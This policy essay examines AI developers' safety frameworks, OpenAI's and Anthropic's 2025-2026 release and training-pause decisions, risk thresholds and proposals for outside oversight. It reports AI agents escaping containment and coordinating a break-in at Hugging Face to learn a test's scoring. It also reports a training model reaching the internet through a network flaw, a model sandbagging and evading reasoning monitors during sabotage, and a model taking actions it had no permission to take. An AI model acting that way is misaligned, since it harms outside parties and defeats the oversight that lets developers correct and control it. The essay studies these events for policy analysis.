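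Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, defended their original conclusion. They found a pronounced decline in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but no significant decline compared with the rest of Southern California. The second comparison seems better, because those counties had the same outbreak. The grades could also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, perhaps through restaurant chains. But Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, doubt that Los Angeles's grades could have cut illness by 20% across the whole region at once.

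New York's results are more encouraging. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports a study by Firestone and Hedberg. After the city began grading restaurants, its rate of salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state, which would add up to about 24% over five years (1 − 0.947^5). This is a correlation, and other things may have changed in the city at the same time.

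Grades can also become less informative. The Transparency Policy Project describes research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. If nearly every restaurant has an A, the grade reassures customers but gives them little information. That comes closer to legitimising bad kitchens than anything in the dispute over Los Angeles, where the worst plausible finding is that the grades had no effect on health.

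### Who reads a system card, and what can they do?

Disclosure seems to work best when people read the information and can act on it. A diner who sees a C grade in a restaurant's window can eat elsewhere. A resident with a figure for a local plant can complain to a named manager. The student estimating the value of a jar had a warning but no second adviser. Competition between advisers might have helped more than the warning. Deck and Tracy suggest in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that competition can make compulsory disclosure unnecessary.

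Researchers, journalists and rival developers read AI system cards closely, and METR has published a review of part of one of Anthropic's risk reports. This largely answers Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection that people can't use the information disclosed to them, since the public can rely on specialists much as residents relied on newspapers to rank polluters.

It is less clear that these readers can do much. Customers can switch to another model, but a bank choosing a chatbot has little reason to care whether the chatbot also helps a stranger make a nerve agent. The people who might die in such an attack may not be customers, in which case they can't switch. Competition protects diners because the person who picks the restaurant is also the one who gets ill. Investors could have more influence, as they seem to have had over polluters, now that Anthropic has had to describe its thresholds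 in a prospectus. Among regulators, the European Commission can do far more with what it reads than California's Attorney General can.

Readers also need figures they can compare. They can compare benzene emissions in tonnes between factories and from year to year. Developers define their thresholds differently and revise them, so readers can't rank companies by the risk they impose. There is also no yearly count of catastrophes that readers could use to tell whose verdicts had been wrong.

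Frameworks look worse than most of these examples in terms of who sets the limit, and rather like the workplace limits before 1974, because developers judge their own products. But it is clearer who wrote them. The chemical limits came from a body with "Governmental" in its name, which hid how much the companies had contributed, whereas everyone can see that OpenAI wrote OpenAI's framework. That advantage may shrink as companies start to describe their frameworks as compliance with state law.

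Moral licensing is the hardest of these effects to assess. A team that has described a danger frankly in a system card might feel freer to release the model, just as the advisers felt freer to inflate their advice. But the advisers were anonymous students playing for a few dollars, and AI safety staff have professional norms and reputations to protect, which could reverse the effect in Sah's experiments. *Nothing to Declare* suggests a more practical remedy, letting people avoid the conflict. A developer cannot stop profiting from its releases, but it could let someone who doesn't profit from them decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

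## Releases stopped, restricted and allowed in 2025 and 2026

Since May 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have judged several models to be above one of their thresholds, or have been unable to show that they were below it. They released most of these models with extra safeguards and withheld or delayed a few.

| Model | Date | Verdict | What people got | What the company held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
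| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out that it had passed the weapons threshold | The model, with stronger filters and security | Help with weapons |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry | The model, with extra safeguards | Help with biological and chemical weapons |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity | The model, with cyber safeguards | Riskier cyber work |
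| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Likely past Anthropic's CB-1 threshold | Access for selected organisations | General release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry | The model, released in stages | Advanced cyber work, except for a few testers at first |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | The same for both, since they are one model | Two versions with different safeguards | More in one version than in the other |
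| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | High in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | The models, with the safeguards from GPT-5.6 | Riskier biological and cyber work |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026 | OpenAI cited its safety standards | Nothing | The whole model |

### Safeguards added as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 was below its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it released the model with the protections it had planned for models above the threshold. Two months later OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and other software to complete tasks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice make a biological weapon, but treated it as having reached the company's High threshold.

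OpenAI did this again for cybersecurity in February 2026, with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*, OpenAI extended those safeguards in March to GPT-5.4, its first general-purpose model to have them.

These releases mildly support the frameworks' defenders, since both companies added costly filters without waiting for proof of danger. The companies might have added filters without a framework, since a terrorist attack planned with a company's chatbot would be terrible for its business. But the frameworks made such safeguards a condition of release, which probably sped up their introduction. There is no public evidence that anyone at either company wanted to withhold these models and lost the argument because the safeguards had met a standard.

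In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had also "likely crossed" the CB-1 threshold, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons. But Anthropic already sold models with protections against helping to make those weapons, so the threshold doesn't explain why it withheld this one from the public. Anthropic seems to have made a separate judgement about cyberattacks, which makes this case better evidence of the company's caution than of what thresholds achieve.

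In September Anthropic released a single model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. The two versions have the same abilities, so they fall on the same side of any capability threshold, and only the safeguards can justify treating them differently. This is a sensible way to serve customers with different needs. It also makes a company that is worried about a model less likely to withhold it entirely, because the company can usually find a version that looks safe enough for some group of customers.

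### A break-in during a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which was not involved in the test. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

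OpenAI's release rules did not apply because it was not releasing anything. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers deployments, which include every frontier model OpenAI plans to offer outside the company and significant agents it uses only in-house. A model still in testing may never reach either stage. The framework requires extra safeguards for models that reach its High threshold in cybersecurity before they are used internally on a large scale, but a capability test does not obviously count as such use. Safeguards during development become a general requirement only at the Critical threshold.

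The framework allows OpenAI to assess a model during development if the company forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release. This provision depends on an accurate forecast. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

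OpenAI's testing method may have added to the danger, because the company tests versions of its models that almost never refuse. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. The company apparently already had adequate protection but did not use it for a model it was asking to attack software.

After the incident, OpenAI paused training and announced that it would rewrite its rules, even though it could have answered its critics by pointing out that it had broken no release rule. This does not fit the claim that developers use frameworks to escape blame, though breaking into another company's systems would have been hard to excuse under any policy.

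Anthropic also had this gap. The Free Press Journal reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations.

### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI called this assessment preliminary and paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it began releasing the model two days later.

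OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that the score was too high because the model had seen some of the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it remembered instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during the test.

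Experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to give it any ideas. Astra took over the browser in 29 hours. When the experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, they gave Astra the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra needed up to 12 hours for the operating system.

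OpenAI also tested Astra on software similar to what it uses to contain its own models. Astra broke 10 of 22 targets, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says its security does not depend on any one of these components, but the result shows why the company might need safeguards well before release.

Some of the evidence suggested that Astra was below the Critical threshold. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges of the hardest kind, which use real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top tier, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical requires a model to exploit flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A company that wanted to avoid a Critical rating could have argued that one browser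 and one operating system were not "many", and cited Irregular's results.

OpenAI was also strict in biology, where it treated Astra as High as a precaution. Astra scored 63% on one test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. It had refused many of the questions, so OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. Astra passed the warning level on three of four such tests.

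These verdicts, especially the Critical one, are evidence that developers don't always find a way to place their models below a threshold.

### "Halt further development"

OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of a model rated Critical until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards.

OpenAI does not appear to have published such a standard, or the framework update it had expected to make, before it released Astra. Its 1 September announcement of the verdict still linked to the April 2025 version. The closest thing to a standard is that announcement's description of the safeguards that Critical models require. They must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing attacks on well-defended critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI did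 not say what success rate the safeguards had to reach, or how long they had to withstand skilled testers to count as robust.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The framework requires it to specify a standard, but not to publish one, so it may have had a fuller version internally. Its High standard also relies on examples rather than figures. And OpenAI stopped a good deal of work on Astra in August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the company's 18 August update said that Astra workloads remained paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems.

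But OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. This was four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical and described the safeguards it thought necessary. OpenAI might say that the duty to halt began only when it confirmed the verdict. In that case the halt began and ended on 1 September, because OpenAI announced the verdict, the required safeguards and its belief that Astra met the requirements all at once.

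This order of events is a bigger problem than the vague wording. If OpenAI had published the standard in June, outsiders could have compared Astra's safeguards with it in September and perhaps found that the safeguards fell short. By September OpenAI knew what its safeguards could do, so it was very unlikely to describe a standard that they failed.

The system card contains a public summary of the internal Safeguards Report, which it says informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's decision that the safeguards "are sufficient for Astra's public launch". The summary does not quantify the remaining risk, and the card does not settle whether the safeguards were good enough.

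### What the public can do with Astra

The restrictions on Astra are substantial. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced cyber tasks, such as writing a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of such requests, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders. For simulated attacks that test a client's defences, the standard version completed 7.4% of requests, compared with 76.9% under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI first gave access for advanced cyber work only to a small group of testers, and planned to expand Daybreak Blue later.

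If the safeguards work, most customers have a much less dangerous model than the one OpenAI judged to be Critical. Some evidence suggests they do work. OpenAI hired four private companies to look for jailbreaks, and none found one serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. Without any other filters, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak prompts about cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This comparison favours Astra because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, which it says it addressed. It thinks any model of this type probably has some jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request.

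The system card is less reassuring about harm that Astra might cause by itself. OpenAI monitors the model's written reasoning for misbehaviour, and found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told it to underperform, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI's new monitoring doesn't cover one of the older ways of connecting to the model, and for certain other requests it can send a warning but cannot pause the conversation.

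OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the July break-in. The test used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and included a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Astra never tried this, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56% of tests. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in late September that a pre-release version of Astra, tested with its cyber filters off, sometimes carried out simulated attacks that nobody had asked for.

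OpenAI deserves credit for publishing so many unflattering results. These results also make the company's conclusion harder to assess, because readers can see the reasons for concern but not how its leaders weighed them against the reasons for release.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, according to Reuters, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. In internal tests the model had sometimes done things it had no permission to do. In November OpenAI said it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

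OpenAI seems to have made this decision because of how GPT-6.1 behaved, rather than how capable it was. A capability threshold can't explain the decision by itself, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level only weeks earlier and later released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same level.

The threshold may still have mattered indirectly. OpenAI had introduced alignment tests for Astra-class models partly because Astra might be Critical, and a model must pass them before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. GPT-6.1 may have failed one of these tests, or the advisory group may have found its safeguards insufficient. OpenAI's leaders may instead simply have lost confidence in the model after another incident that month.

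Whatever the exact reason for withholding the model, OpenAI had announced no rule that a model must stay within its authorised scope a certain percentage of the time. It used its judgement and decided against release, which counts against critics' claim that a company's own procedure will always end in release. But without a fixed rule, OpenAI could also have released the model, and outsiders could not have shown that it had broken a promise.

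### What stopped the training runs

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused training several times in 2026.

| When | What the company stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in, for two weeks | Some of OpenAI's frontier training, including some for Astra | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| From 7 August | OpenAI's work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | OpenAI could not rule out Critical |
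| Until 28 August | A large OpenAI training run for future versions of Astra | The break-in and the doubts about Astra |
| September, for 11 days | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | A model in training got round its network controls |
| From November to January | Initial training of Anthropic's next model | Safety and security work; Amodei said no incident had prompted it |

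Some of these pauses delayed research. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said researchers could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a research model in training exploited a badly configured part of the network and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order.

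Only the pause of 7 August was clearly a response to a capability threshold. Doubts about Astra also contributed to the delay of the large training run. In the same month as its own delay, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. This may have influenced the decision, but Amodei has not attributed the delay to it. The other two pauses followed incidents. This suggests that companies respond more readily to incidents than to test results, although the record covers only one year and the pauses came from only two companies.

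The pauses also affected products much less than research. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days after the September incident. On 29 September, probably while the 11-day halt was still in force, it added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Released models have safeguards that a model in training lacks, which may justify the difference, but OpenAI still sold new ways to use a Critical model after an incident serious enough to stop training.

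### The rewritten framework

On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra as its reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. OpenAI said the same day that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin reports that OpenAI no longer considered the framework suited to the systems it was building.

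Three and a half months later, at the start of December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version, but it has changed its practices. It has made its new monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as Sol, and has introduced safety cases and reviews at each stage. These improvements address the gap that the July break-in exposed. But OpenAI announced them in blog posts, so it is unclear which it considers binding. It could also drop one more quietly than it could delete a rule from the framework.

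The delay also meant that OpenAI placed both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra at the Critical level while the framework that defined that level was under revision. If the new version contains a Critical standard, OpenAI will have written it after releasing at least two models that would have to meet it.

It is also unclear who will apply the new rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the break-in. OpenAI says the team still exists.

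On 30 November OpenAI called on all leading developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the company wants the first test to be whether developers can monitor their models well enough. Yet OpenAI restarted its own large training run before it had published the requirements for Critical safeguards. OpenAI also said that Astra was harder to monitor than the model it replaced, though Astra might still pass the test, depending on what counts as "well enough".

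### Would Astra have come out anyway?

Without a framework, OpenAI would probably still have released Astra, perhaps earlier. OpenAI says it delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. The framework gave OpenAI a reason to delay, because it had defined the Critical threshold more than a year before OpenAI had a model that might meet it. The framework also made it harder for OpenAI to keep quiet about the danger, because the company had promised to publish its test results for major releases.

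But the July break-in would have given OpenAI a strong reason to strengthen its safeguards even without a threshold. The break-in and the first doubts about Astra came within about four weeks of each other, and OpenAI cites both to explain what it did. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay each caused. OpenAI had also just apologised for the break-in, so it might have limited cyber functions even without a threshold.

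The answer changes if one compares the release with what the framework seemed to promise in 2025. A reader at that time would reasonably have expected OpenAI to stop work on a Critical model and continue only after publishing a standard. OpenAI's actual conduct was considerably more permissive. Anyone who had relied on the promise, such as a legislator who thought a binding limit unnecessary, would have expected more restraint than OpenAI showed, though this does not mean that the framework caused the release.

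To show that the framework legitimised Astra, a critic would need evidence that somebody with influence wanted to wait but gave way because the safeguards had officially been judged "sufficient". No such evidence is public. The official verdict also did not convince everyone, judging by an eWeek headline about why the model was so controversial. The advisory group's recommendation, the full Safeguards Report and any record of what the board's safety committee thought of them could settle the question, but the public has only the company's statement that its leadership found the safeguards sufficient.

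## Limits on risk itself, set or checked by outsiders

OpenAI's leaders judged Astra's safeguards sufficient without publishing how much risk remained or what level would have been unacceptable. Nuclear operators and aircraft designers must use figures for both. Some proposals would require AI developers to do the same, while others would keep thresholds based on capability but let someone other than the developer set or apply them.

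### One in a billion per flight-hour

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, whatever the cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from two industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator calls a risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Companies with such limits estimate their risk and, if it exceeds the limit, add safety measures and estimate again.

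The charge that limits excuse harm seems weaker for risks between the two British figures. A plant with a risk of 1 in 50,000 is under the upper limit, but its operator must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. OpenAI's advisory group, by contrast, can recommend deployment as soon as it finds a risk "sufficiently" minimised.

The units in which a limit is set also matter. If 10,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year and only just meet the aviation limit, one of them will suffer such a failure about every 33 years. If airlines double the number of flights, these failures will happen twice as often, although every aircraft still meets the limit. A limit on each AI model has a similar weakness, because the total risk grows with the number of models.

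### Twenty models at 1 in 10,000

Suppose a regulator allows each model a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and companies have 20 such models in use. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.2% a year (1 − 0.9999^20), or roughly once in 500 years.

| Limit for each model, per year | Chance of a catastrophe from 20 models in one year | Chance over ten years |
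|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 87% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 0.02% |

To keep the whole industry at 1 in 10,000, the regulator would have to hold each of the 20 models to about 1 in 200,000, and tighten the limit whenever a company released another model. The risks would not really be independent, because one jailbreak could work on several companies' models. That would make catastrophes more likely to happen close together, but the average number would stay the same.

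In *Responsible Scaling*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) looked for a suitable figure in other industries' limits on single events that kill at least 1,000 people. They chose these because governments often set stricter limits for such events than for isolated deaths. One survey found that the maximum tolerated frequency ranged from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 10 billion a year. The figure in the example above is therefore at the lax end, and a regulator following other industries could choose a limit up to a million times stricter.

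Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. It tentatively set the fourth level at the point where misuse of AI in some field, such as biology, would pose as much risk as everything else. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite research suggesting that the chance of a biological catastrophe without AI may be about 1% a year. If so, a model could add almost another 1% a year before reaching the fourth level, about 100 times the laxest limit in the survey. A company could also choose a study with a convenient baseline. Anderson-Samways and colleagues recommend stating the added risk as an absolute figure, and want a government or industry body to standardise the thresholds eventually.

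Their figures apply to a model before it has safeguards, so a company would use them to determine when it needs stronger protection. They say companies should then keep adding safeguards until the remaining risk falls below a limit fixed in advance. This second limit would fix the weakest part of OpenAI's procedure, in which the company decides what counts as sufficient after it has seen the model and the safeguards.

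### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Airlines fly millions of hours a year, and engineers can test aircraft parts until they break. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and without a reliable estimate of the risk, a company cannot tell whether it is under the limit.

In an invented example, a company must keep the expected number of successful chemical attacks with its model's help below one per 10,000 years, and people make 20 serious attempts a year. Without safeguards, the model could give each attacker at most a 0.0005% chance of success. If safeguards stopped 99% of attackers from getting help, the limit for those who got through would rise to 0.05%, and if they stopped 99.9%, it would rise to 0.5%.

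The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was far too small to detect a difference of half a percentage point. The number of attempts is also a guess. With 200 attempts instead of 20, each permitted chance would be ten times lower.

Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates are too unreliable to decide releases by themselves. They propose using a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, roughly as follows:

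1. A company, or preferably a regulator, decides how much risk is acceptable.
2. Analysts model the ways in which an AI system could lead to harm.
3. They use the model to find the capability at which the risk would pass the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. The company tests for that capability and requires those safeguards.

American nuclear regulators already use risk limits in a similar way, to work out which safety measures are adequate. Koessler and colleagues want the limit to inform the capability threshold but not determine it, because companies and regulators also have to weigh benefits, costs and uncertainty. They admit that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk, but they think it would discourage motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable.

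Astra shows why the order matters. On the same day, OpenAI described the safeguards a Critical model needs and said that Astra had them. If OpenAI had published a risk limit in 2025, outsiders could have asked whether those safeguards kept Astra below that limit, and OpenAI would have had to give at least a rough answer. It would also have had to explain why the much lower harm floor in its legal framework did not change the capability thresholds.

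### Critics who want the numbers published

The 2023 critique by simeon_c compares company policies with ordinary risk management, which, like SaferAI's benchmark, starts from a stated level of acceptable risk. The early policies listed dangerous capabilities without first stating an acceptable level of risk. Anthropic also called one danger "unlikely", which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. simeon_c suggests that independent experts and forecasters estimate such risks numerically, for example the yearly chance that a particular country steals a model.

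AI companies' estimates of risk would be rough, but that isn't a reason not to publish them. The best objection is that reactor engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown because they know how reactors fail, whereas nobody understands language models that well. But simeon_c points out that nuclear regulators began estimating rare accidents when they understood those accidents poorly too.

We will not be able to correct rough estimates quickly from experience, though. In 2023 simeon_c asked some forecasters and researchers for the yearly chance that a model at Anthropic's third safety level would cause human extinction, and got answers as high as 5%. Anthropic released its first model with third-level protections in May 2025. At 5% a year, the chance of surviving the 19 months since then would have been 92%, so our survival is very weak evidence about which estimate was right.

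Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a related criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though they speak only for themselves. They reviewed five frameworks and found that none stated an acceptable level of residual risk or provided for estimating any probabilities. They also object to companies' wording. For example, Google DeepMind describes what it will do with models "reaching" a critical level, but it can only know which models *it has assessed* as reaching one. Its wording may lead readers to forget that the company could miss a dangerous model.

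Collman and colleagues expect the objection that any number a company published would be disputed. They answer that this is "the whole point", because critics can't correct an estimate they have never seen. They add that NASA often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop.

NASA also shows how risk estimates can mislead. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The managers' figure was far too low, and it probably reassured people more than no figure would have. An AI company's managers would be under similar pressure to underestimate risk. Publishing an estimate helps only if outsiders know enough to challenge it, so they also need access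 to the information behind it.

Collman and colleagues propose that companies stop when the estimated risk exceeds the expected benefits. This rule could be weaker than a fixed limit because, like xAI's provision, it lets a valuable enough product justify a large risk.

Khlaaf and Myers West worry less about missing numbers than about developers' thresholds displacing stricter existing standards, mainly in military use. The best reply is that regulators had set no such limit for chatbots sold to the public, so developers' thresholds had little to displace in that market. Koessler and colleagues also take their examples from established industries and call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to set limits. A risk threshold can therefore bring older standards into AI, as long as someone other than the developer sets it.

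### Federal hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an unsigned American proposal, describes how the government could take over setting the thresholds. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would have six months to publish them, after checking them against real incidents.

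The proposal is based on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic also based its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, and the two schemes are similar: a more dangerous model needs stronger safeguards and may presumably be released once it has them. The proposal changes who sets the thresholds and who chooses the safeguards. This would prevent a company from revising a threshold just as its own model approached it, but the proposal doesn't set a limit on the probability of harm that remains with every safeguard in place.

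A team of federal examiners would work inside each leading company and check its safeguards while it built its models. Examiners already work inside big banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon stations staff in weapons factories. The AI examiners would have full access to facilities and models, but would have to limit their work to national security, leaving out business decisions and content moderation. An examiner might have noticed in July that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face.

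The proposal says the examiners would "identify and address" risks, but not whether they could stop a release. Its penalties for companies that conceal serious risks, recklessly disregard warning signs or misrepresent their models appear in the section on military and intelligence systems, so a company that disclosed a risk honestly and released a commercial model anyway might face no penalty. The proposal also criticises the lack of any equivalent, for military AI, of the reviews and tests a new weapon must pass. This diagnosis differs slightly from Khlaaf and Myers West's, because it treats the older standards as never having been applied to AI, but the proposal also calls for strict standards.

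Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had published a similar blueprint in August. ARI wants the federal government to set binding standards for each developer's framework, with government examiners to check compliance. Private verifiers would help only later, once their market could resist capture, in which verifiers come to serve the companies they check.

Government examiners can be captured too, if they share an office with a company's staff for years. ARI addresses this in a scenario about an imaginary developer, Unicorn. Unicorn's resident examiners know about a new model for months, but a separate team from a national laboratory comes to test it 45 days before the company plans to use it internally. These specialists test the same kind of danger at every company, so they can compare Unicorn's model with its rivals' and have less reason to be loyal to Unicorn.

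### Evaluators with employees' access

Companies have started to admit outsiders without waiting for a law. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that evaluators were already working with internal access to Anthropic by the end of November. Amodei now wants the law to require evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

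This arrangement mainly improves the testing step. An embedded evaluator can find out whether staff tried hard enough to elicit a model's abilities, and can read results that never reach the system card. But an evaluator who thinks the company's threshold is too high, or its idea of "sufficient" too generous, can only object. The company could also end a voluntary arrangement if it became inconvenient. In a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published in September, groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute said that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

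What evaluators judge matters as much as how much they can see. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026) reports that when Governor Newsom asked for advice on further safety measures that autumn, OpenAI recommended that California separate technical assessments from compliance audits. Technical assessors would judge the evidence that a model is safe, so a company with lax rules could not rely on passing a compliance audit alone.

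Anthropic advised California to pay evaluators from a state-run fund so that they would not depend on the companies they assess. A day later, news emerged that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft federal bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That condition stops developers from paying for a particular result, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract next year still has a reason to be lenient, so Anthropic's plan for California is better on this point.

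### Who could say no?

Anthropic's draft would also let a federal judge suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request. The model would have to pose a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

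The nerve agent attack that kills 200 people in a railway station is well above the limit of 50, but on this description a judge could not suspend a model for enabling it, because a nerve agent is a chemical weapon. The word "imminent" could exclude other attacks too. A model with a 1% chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 5,000 people would cause 50 deaths a year on average, but a judge might not call an attack imminent if it would probably not happen for decades. Like SB 53, the draft specifies how bad the harm must be but not how likely.

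Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, which would make companies submit models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release.

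| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests the model | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies | Resident federal examiners | Not specified |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The bill itself, by defining the risk that justifies a halt | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
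| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government |
| American AI Security Act | The Commerce Department, with the NSA and others | The NSA | The NSA, in effect, unless its review is late |
| MONITOR Act | The government, through licensing | Independent verification organisations | The government, whose approval each release needs |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary |

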